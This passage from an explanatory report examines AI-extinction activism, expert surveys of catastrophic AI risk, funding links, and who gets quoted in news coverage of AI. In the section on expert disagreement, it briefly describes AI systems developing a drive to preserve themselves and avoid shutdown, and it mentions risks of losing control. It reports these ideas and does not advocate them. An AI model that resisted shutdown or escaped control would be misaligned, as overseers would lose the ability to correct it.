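Both kinds of campaign expect people to accuse them of opposing technology. Pull The Plug writes that it is not "anti-AI". Ben Schmidt, a leader of PauseAI Deutschland, told the crowd in Berlin much the same thing.

### Extinction or electricity bills

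Campaigners who agree that AI could be catastrophic still disagree about what to say first. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, argues for starting with jobs and children. It argues that extinction is a weak message because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and cannot connect the end of the world with their own lives. In the paper's test of messages on 1,063 people, extinction came last in every demographic group. The hope is that worry about everyday harms will make AI a bigger political issue, and that politicians will then pass laws that also reduce the larger risks.

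There is a practical reason to doubt this last step. A measure can satisfy people's complaints without making a catastrophe any less likely.

| Complaint | A measure that could answer it | Likely effect on the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Data centres pay for their own power | Slightly slower, because of the cost |
| Chatbots that harm children | Age checks and liability | Almost none |
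| Lost jobs | Compensation paid from a tax on automation | Somewhat slower, if demand falls |
| Extinction | A treaty that limits training | Much slower, if countries enforce it |

A company could build a data centre with its own power station, win over the neighbours, and train a dangerous model there. This is a reason to ask for the ban directly, as ControlAI does. ControlAI adds that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI and that preventing it requires "common knowledge" of the threat, which nobody can create by campaigning on other issues. But a small movement may get nothing by asking for a treaty, while blocking enough data centres could reduce the computing power available for training, at least until companies build elsewhere.

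Choosing campaign themes by testing them also raises a question of honesty. Rehman believes AI could end humanity within two years and says she cries about it a few times a week, so it would be odd for her to knock on doors and talk about water bills. Nirit Weiss-Blatt already accuses the movement of disguising its fear of extinction as something more respectable, and a campaign built on tested themes would give that accusation some support. A parent who joined to make chatbots safer might also resent having been used for another purpose.

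People who worry mainly about jobs, copyright or the local water supply hardly face this dilemma, because they already campaign on what worries them most. Many of them regard extinction as a distraction, so a joint campaign has to leave it out or let each group bring its own signs. March Against The Machines seems to have done the latter. Its sign-up form did not mention extinction, but Mills saw placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

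### Slogans, alliances and blockades

Critics complain that campaigns simplify what experts say, and StopAI is a good example. Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction covered three decades, but in November 2025 Kaufmyn, citing no single source, spoke of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. A campaigner could reply that some researchers do expect disaster much sooner than Hinton, and that Kaufmyn taught computer science for over 40 years and can form her own opinion. Both replies are fair, but a group that relies on Hinton's authority should also report his time frame.

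Another objection is that these alliances agree only on what they oppose. Some opponents of a data centre want less AI, while others would accept the building in the next county. This matters little when they are trying to block a building, because they can all vote no for different reasons. Writing a law is harder, because they have to agree on what it should permit. Irreplaceable postpones the need for that agreement by asking for a freeze first and rules later. Pull The Plug answers the objection more fully, because its allies need to agree only that an assembly should decide, and can then argue before it for different outcomes.

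Disruptive protest has drawn the strongest criticism. In August 2026 police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). After Kaufmyn's conviction, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the jury had rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Officers had offered to let the group keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

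The blockade probably put the public in little danger because it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, though the chained doors could still have trapped anyone inside. The judge dismissed one of the four charges, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026) condemned the sentence on behalf of the HRRC, a human rights group, as punishment for peaceful protest. StopAI's members never denied blocking the doors. They claimed a right to take non-violent action against an imminent threat to their lives and wanted a trial so that ordinary people would hear about that threat.

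The court gave the defendants something close to what Pull The Plug asks for, a jury of ordinary people informed by an expert, Stuart Russell, who testified for the defence. The jurors convicted Kaufmyn on every count, which she said made her "disappointed in humans". But they had to decide whether she had broken the law, and the verdict doesn't show what they thought of Russell's warning. StopAI has since begun to demonstrate outside City Hall instead. Kaufmyn said this was because it is legislators who have to stop the companies, though a city's legislators can do little about a worldwide ban.

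On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that the authorities believed came from Kirchner. The next day StopAI announced that Kirchner had assaulted another member, and that his statements had made the group fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Kirchner said he no longer had any connection with StopAI. The group had warned the people it was campaigning against rather than hide the danger to protect its reputation. Critics can still ask whether telling people that a company is about to kill their families will push a few of them towards violence. Many alarming messages carry that risk, including accurate ones about war or pollution, so it is a reason to insist on non-violence and report threats early, as StopAI did, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

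## Do AI experts agree, and how independent are they?

Campaigners who warn of extinction and critics who say donors manufactured the alarm both make claims about what AI researchers believe. Surveys are a better test of those claims than open letters. Most researchers surveyed think AI could do serious harm and want more work on safety, but their estimates of extinction risk differ greatly.

### Where the figure of 5 per cent comes from

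The most cited estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could find who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals in 2022, and offered each person $50. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) answered.

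Roughly half of the respondents saw a question about the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. It was the same in 2022, when only 149 people saw the question.

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so at least half of these researchers said 5 per cent or more, and at least half said 5 per cent or less. Campaigners usually quote the first fact, but a sceptic could quote the second just as accurately.

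The median also hides how far apart the answers are. Suppose two groups of ten researchers answer the same question.

| Group | Answers (per cent) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 5 | 25 |

Group A could probably agree on a policy, but Group B has four members who see no danger and four who might want to ban the technology. The headline for either group could still be that experts put the risk at 5 per cent.

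The real answers look more like group B's. Their mean was 16.2 per cent, over three times the median, and at least a quarter of respondents said 19 per cent or more. In the whole survey, 68 per cent thought that AI better than humans at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of those optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction.

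### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents a narrower question, about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this probability should be no higher than the one for the broader question. The median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question, perhaps because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

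Timing questions had a similar problem. Respondents as a group gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Members of the public are even easier to sway. In one study, their median estimate of existential risk from AI fell from 5 per cent to about one in 15 million when the question included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but their own estimate of 5 per cent is still a rough guess.

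Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking them for probabilities. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3 per cent of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named the alignment and control of AI, while malicious use came first with 11 per cent. Karanam reasonably concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalypse. But the question measures how important people consider an issue compared with others. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

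Individual estimates, often called "p(doom)", are even harder to compare. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99 per cent and Yann LeCun less than 1 per cent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists several figures from autumn 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person could hold both views, because they are estimates of different things.

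Some researchers object to the AI Impacts questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, read them and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate how worried researchers are.

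Grace, in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that 95 per cent of people who began answering reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5 per cent, which is the best evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the result. But this also means that some of the answers came from people who had barely considered the subject, and who may have meant little more by 5 per cent than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The London survey cannot settle the matter either, since only about 4 per cent of the people contacted replied.

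### Who counts as an expert

A survey organiser can raise or lower the estimate by choosing different experts. In February 2026, attendees at an invitation-only summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, according to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. The survey's organisers acknowledged that such people have usually already concluded that the risk is worth devoting their careers to. One critic estimated that those invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, so the median may not even reflect the views of safety researchers as a whole.

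People who attend an event because of its topic can have very different views from the wider field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5 per cent before a public event on the subject at Harvard.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruits more widely. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answers new questions every month or so. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that only 63 of the 277 experts in one 2025 round were computer scientists; the rest were economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, gives the panel's estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period this century. The median was 2 per cent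 if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. After three rounds, the average estimated chance of catastrophe within five years, assuming no new precautions, was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. But "catastrophe" covered either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so an expert who expected very expensive fraud could give the same answer as one who expected mass death. The researchers had first tried a threshold of $10 billion but found that some harms already exceeded it.

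| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated or named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers; 15% response | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Karanam, 2025 | 3,718 AI researchers; about 4% response | Their greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 2026 | 59 summit attendees who let the organisers publish their answers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
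| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Standing panel of experts | AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% or 10%, depending on progress |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 risk specialists; 20% response where known | Catastrophe within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

An expert can dismiss extinction and still expect serious harm. The median expert on the wider panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

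Experts are nonetheless more hopeful than the public. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 other adults in 2024. It reported in 2025 that 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In spring 2026, 57.5 per cent of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were also positive.

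None of these groups has all the relevant knowledge. A computer scientist may know how a model works without knowing how governments react to emergencies or how often confident predictions fail. For help with prediction, some organisers turn to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among AI specialists. But superforecasters earned their records on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

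*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about AI risk, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 researchers and engineers, about 10 per cent of the people contacted. Their beliefs fell into two clusters: one group saw future AI as a tool that its owners could always switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would pursue the same intermediate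 aims, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

The link is weak, however. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field gave respondents a short text, in some cases by Stuart Russell, and their views hardly changed. This result does not support the explanation, though a few pages may not be enough to test it. The more worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

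Even so, 77 per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Experts can agree on these points much more easily than on a probability of extinction, because even a small risk can justify some research.

In *Why They Disagree*, first published in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compared the arguments of optimistic and pessimistic experts. They used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values, then looked for the points where the two sides' arguments became incompatible. On existential risk, the speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

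They compare, for example, LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI could do at the time. LeCun expects gradual development, in which people can correct mistakes and build defences, such as a personal AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages from other AI systems. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent safety would require error-free software and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

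Values mattered far more when the podcast's guests discussed AI companions. One speaker might count less loneliness as a success, while another might deny that a relationship with a machine is the kind of connection people need. More data on loneliness would not settle that disagreement. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and their public arguments may differ from their private reasons, but the result fits the surveys. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still estimate its probability very differently.

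The disagreement about causes is partly about how far to trust institutions. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected early disasters to make governments act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Others doubted that society could adapt in time. Someone who trusts governments to learn from an accident can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still give a lower estimate of the risk than someone who expects companies to ignore every warning.

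Argument alone seems to do little to reduce experts' disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. After months of structured discussion, they had barely converged. In the Delphi study, too, experts still differed sharply over the worst outcomes after reading each other's reasons.

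### What the progress of 2026 changes

Many experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an even chance that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, in November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

A 2025 forecast looks somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A proof in 2026 is consistent with that, but it fits less well with the forecasts of the quarter of the panel who, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), put the chance at 30 per cent or less.

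Progress in software also surprised people. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest programming task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Yet over the previous nine months, the experts had only slightly raised their rating of how important AI would be in 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

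Faster progress matters because the same experts think it makes catastrophe more likely. Their median estimate of the risk is 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures and gives rapid progress a one in five chance would put the overall risk at 3.6 per cent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10). If they raised that chance to four in five, the risk would rise to 8.4 per cent. Medians don't combine exactly like this, but the example shows how news about AI's progress in mathematics or programming can reasonably change an estimate of the risk.

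Such news cannot settle the matter, because in the panel's rapid scenario AI matches the best humans at physical as well as mental work by 2030, and a proof in number theory is little evidence of progress in robotics. A sceptic can also point out that AI reached some milestones decades early without killing millions of people. That is weak evidence against predictions of disaster at this level of ability, but not against fears about the next generation of models.

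Some specialists became more worried. Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that, by November, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose slower and 38 per cent chose faster. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show how many people changed their minds.

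### Employers and donors

Many AI experts have a financial tie to the industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs at North American universities went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Company employees helped write 38 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of AI professors at four leading universities. More than half of the professors whose funding sources they could identify had received money from large technology companies.

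Researchers in companies and universities mostly give similar answers about extinction, whereas their answers should differ if employers shaped their views. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey both groups had medians of at least 5 per cent, and in the London survey about 3 per cent of each named existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. In Field's survey, industry employees were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were fewer than 20 of them. These results are poor support for the idea that researchers talk about extinction to help their employers. The comparison is imperfect because many academics have company funding or hope for a company job.

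Where experts work seems to matter more when the question is about the companies themselves. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts in private companies. The gap could reflect loyalty, inside knowledge, or the tendency of people who distrust companies not to join them.

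Safety research outside the companies depends heavily on a few donors. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $300 million on AI safety by 2023, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It provided over $5 million to launch Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute were also among the first funders of LawZero, the safety organisation Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Russell and Bengio, two of the best-known academics who warn about AI, are therefore independent of the companies in one sense, but not of the donors whom critics of such warnings complain about.

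The social ties are also close. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 42 per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Donors and companies also draw on the same people. One respondent to the 2026 summit survey wrote that most AI safety fellowships, which donors often fund, act as "internship programmes for the labs". The respondent considered this fine but not enough.

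These connections extend to the surveys. The AI Impacts paper acknowledges help from Tallinn, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Grace says that money for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported another survey of experts, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it did not influence the results. Knowing who paid for a survey is a reason to check its questions and response rate, but it does not show that either is flawed.

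Donors can also change the apparent balance of expert opinion without influencing anyone's answer. Suppose 90 researchers put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and ten put it at 40. The average estimate is 8.5 per cent. A donor then pays for 20 new research posts and fills them with people who already believe the risk is 40 per cent. The average rises to 13.75 per cent, while the median stays at 5.

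## Whose voices lead news coverage of AI?

Most people never read a survey of AI researchers, so their impression of expert opinion depends largely on whom journalists quote. Researchers study this through content analysis, which means systematically coding articles for features such as sources and tone. In the main counts since 2018, people from companies are the largest group of sources, yet coverage has become more critical of AI over the same period.

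"Leading" the news can mean several things. Researchers may count the people an article quotes, identify the event that prompted it, or judge whether its tone is favourable. These measures gave different results for the extinction statement of May 2023, when a campaigning non-profit prompted the coverage but the articles named professors and chief executives.

### The "industry-led debate" of 2018

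*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry provided 33 per cent of the individual sources, almost twice as many as academia. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* repeats the main figures.

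Academics supplied about 17 per cent of the sources, according to the Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* Industry supplied about a third, six times government's share of 5 or 6 per cent. Companies led this coverage mainly by giving journalists something to write about, rather than by supplying most of the sources. A company that chooses when to launch a product also influences when articles about AI appear and what they discuss, even if half the people in them are sceptical.

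The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, adds that most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior executives. It also describes the 33 per cent differently, as the share of articles based on industry sources. The share of articles can differ from the share of sources. If every article quoted one executive and two other people, industry would supply a third of the sources but appear in all of the articles.

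Journalists in the study often presented AI as a solution to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, and seldom asked whether it was the best one. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination and other ethical issues. A Canadian team similarly wrote of its own country's coverage that "tech news tends to be techno-optimistic". But industry voices were not always optimistic. Elon Musk, who was already warning that AI could threaten humanity, appeared in 12 per cent of the British articles.

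The 2018 figures describe the press four years before ChatGPT, though people still cite them as if they described the news today.

### Sources and tone in three American newspapers

Vicsek and colleagues had coders examine the sources and tone of 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. This was a fairly quiet period for AI coverage in the three papers, after a peak in 2019 and before a surge in 2023. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 per cent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 per cent.

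The coders also recorded whether an article quoted people who were invested in the AI product it discussed. Such a person could be an executive selling a system or a university researcher describing one they had helped to build. The study gives percentages, which convert into these numbers of articles:

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Neither dominant | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
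| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 37 (71%) | 4 (8%) | 11 (21%) |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 53 (46%) | 25 (22%) | 37 (32%) |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 5 (12%) | 7 (17%) | 29 (71%) |

The share of mostly favourable articles falls by 59 percentage points from the top row to the bottom row. This gap may reflect the subjects of the articles rather than developers' influence on journalists, because a reporter usually has a story before choosing whom to call. A reporter covering a product launch will call the developer, and one covering a wrongful arrest will call the suspect's lawyer. Those articles would probably differ in tone even if neither reporter quoted anybody.

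The choice of newspaper causes a similar problem. Suppose 70 per cent of a business paper's articles are favourable to AI and 20 per cent of a general paper's are, regardless of whom they quote. The business paper publishes 40 articles that quote only developers and ten that quote other people, while the general paper publishes ten and 40. Of the 50 articles that quote only developers, 30 will be favourable (28 from the business paper and two from the general one). Of the other 50, only 15 will be (seven and eight). Quoting developers seems to double the favourable coverage, although in this example it has no effect.

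Benefits dominated in 58 per cent of The Wall Street Journal's articles but only 29 per cent of The Washington Post's. This difference between the papers can explain at most 29 points of the 59-point gap, because if sources and stories made no difference within each paper, the favourable share in every row of the table would lie between 29 and 58 per cent. The other 30 points or more must come from the people quoted, the kind of story, or both. Separating those two would require comparing articles about the same event that quoted different people.

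Journalists can also criticise a product without quoting a critic. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38 per cent of those in The New York Times focused mainly on costs, compared with 7 per cent of those in The Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues read the critical articles closely and found that the journalists had supplied the negative opinions themselves.

Experts from outside companies were less critical than one might expect. Benefits dominated in 43 per cent of the 134 articles in which they appeared, and costs in 34 per cent. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that many of these experts were describing their own systems, and that a researcher without a company job may still be attached to a project or hope for funding. Articles that quoted politicians or former employees of technology companies were much more negative.

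Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those focused mainly on AI's drawbacks. Eight articles are too few to say much about how activists affect tone, but campaigners were not leading this coverage. A few articles mentioned extinction and five mentioned mass job losses, while more than half complained about the limits of what AI could do. PauseAI and ControlAI did not yet exist, so campaigners may have been less marginal by 2026.

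### After ChatGPT

The tone changed quickly after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage in the six months before and after the release. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842.

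A language-processing model labelled every sentence about AI by the situations it described, such as somebody giving a warning or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Some of that rise could be because the later articles mentioned AI a third more often, and so had more chances to include a sentence about danger. But danger-related labels also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all labels, which longer discussions of AI would not by themselves cause. Warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels.

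Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those published before ChatGPT's release and about two-thirds of those published afterwards. Some of the others described AI as a protection against danger or identified no clear risk. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, and much of the rest came from threats that the article left vague.

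References to leaders and to people making statements also became more common, which Ryazanov and colleagues interpret as a growing role for leaders and experts. But their leadership label covers chief executives as well as politicians, and their example is a sentence about Sam Altman. The finding is therefore as compatible with a debate led by industry as with one led by experts.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) counted the sources in New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67 per cent worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 per cent of the people it mentioned came from civil society organisations. The industry share is twice the British figure from 2018, but that isn't good evidence of an increase, because the two studies covered different newspapers and Barakat doesn't say how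 many articles were in the sample.

Barakat also noticed that several of the paper's articles called people from industry "AI experts", while another called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". Barakat thinks this suggests to readers that real expertise belongs to the industry. But "outside" could equally suggest that the professor is independent, and so more trustworthy. A stronger example is an article that named its industry experts but none of the "civil society groups and academics" whose worries it reported, so readers could look up only the industry experts' records.

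Counting quotations also doesn't reveal an article's assumptions. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics of journalism assume. Articles in all three newspapers described struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. But they also tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI altogether.

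That criticism resembles Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's complaint that AI optimists and pessimists both regard the technology as inevitable. It would also explain how an article full of alarming quotations could still help the industry by leaving out the possibility of refusing the technology. Reading the articles can't show whether the papers' readers came to see AI as unstoppable.

Newspapers can also differ over who should deal with a problem. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal assigned responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. In Entman's terms, how responsibility is assigned affects the cause and the remedy, which a measure of positive or negative tone leaves out.

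### Critical news with company sources

A newspaper can become much more critical without quoting companies any less. Suppose it publishes 100 articles about AI a year and quotes a company in 90 of them. Articles about launches are favourable 80 per cent of the time, and articles about harm 10 per cent of the time. In the first year, 70 articles are about launches and 30 about harm, so 59 are favourable (56 + 3). In the second year, 40 are about launches and 60 about harm, so only 38 are favourable (32 + 6), and more of the companies' quotes are responses to accusations.

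Executives seem to have been the main voices in news coverage of AI in 2026, even as it became more negative. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), the most recent count of these voices, covers 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets between January and June. It was produced for CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for public relations clients. Positive articles fell from 57 per cent of coverage in 2025 to 47 per cent, while negative ones rose from 13 to 28 per cent. Chief executives and other senior executives together made up 55 per cent of the commentators.

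| Study | Coverage | Companies | Academics and other experts | Campaigners and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, 2018 | 33% of sources | About 17% of sources | No separate figure |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies, 2021–22 | In 75% of articles | In 64% of articles | In 4% of articles |
| Barakat | The New York Times, early 2024 | 67% of people quoted | Within the other 33% | 3.5% of people mentioned |
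| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, early 2026 | 55% of commentators | 14% of commentators | 3% of commentators |

Companies come first in every row and campaigners never reach 5 per cent, but the figures can't be read as a trend because each study counted something different in different newspapers. The 2026 count also needs some caution. According to its summary, chief executives accounted for almost half of all commentators, but its chart shows them at 30 per cent and other senior executives at 25. The count was designed to advise companies on their reputations, and its classification of articles may suit that purpose better than research. Regulators, at 22 per cent, were more prominent in it than academics.

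News coverage that features company voices can be negative, partly because some of it concerns layoffs. Sanchis reports that layoffs were the subject of 11 per cent of the coverage of chief executives and AI, and that 52 per cent of those articles were negative and 18 per cent positive. An executive may hope for good publicity by announcing that AI will make the company more productive, but the reporter will also want to know how many people are losing their jobs.

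Anthropic's share of news mentions among AI companies grew from 4 per cent in 2025 to 17 per cent in early 2026, second only to OpenAI. Sanchis attributes this to the company's public disputes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. A government's action may prompt such a story, its main voice may be a company's chief executive, and its message may be that AI is dangerous. People who hold the company-interest position can point out that Dario Amodei's warnings still advertise Anthropic, but a researcher coding the same article for tone would probably call it negative about AI.

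Coverage of critics isn't always sympathetic either. *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat*, by Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that campaigns against conservative media, describes how Fox Business changed its coverage of people who oppose data centres. In 2025 and early 2026 the channel sometimes reported their concerns about water, electricity and local control, but it later presented them more often as a threat to American competitiveness or national security. A count of mentions might suggest that these opponents had gained influence over the news when the channel had turned against them.

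### Which risks the news covers, and where

Studies of several countries suggest that extinction gets much less news coverage than the arguments about it might lead one to expect. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of these articles. Risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent, and risks to legal rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9 per cent.

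The 7 per cent is a share of articles about harm, so it overstates how much of all AI news mentioned existential risks. The researchers started with 42,853 articles about AI, and the roughly 1,180 that mentioned existential risks make up under 3 per cent of them. They could not retrieve most paywalled articles, and GPT-4o sorted some articles incorrectly, but neither problem is likely to change the finding that existential risk was a minor subject.

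These figures make it unlikely that extinction pushed immediate harms out of the news in general. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could answer that the average covers 34 months and may hide a few weeks, such as those after the open letters of 2023, when extinction was a leading subject and politicians were paying close attention. A week-by-week count would test this. Their claim would then be that extinction displaced immediate harms at a bad time, not that it did so across the press as a whole.

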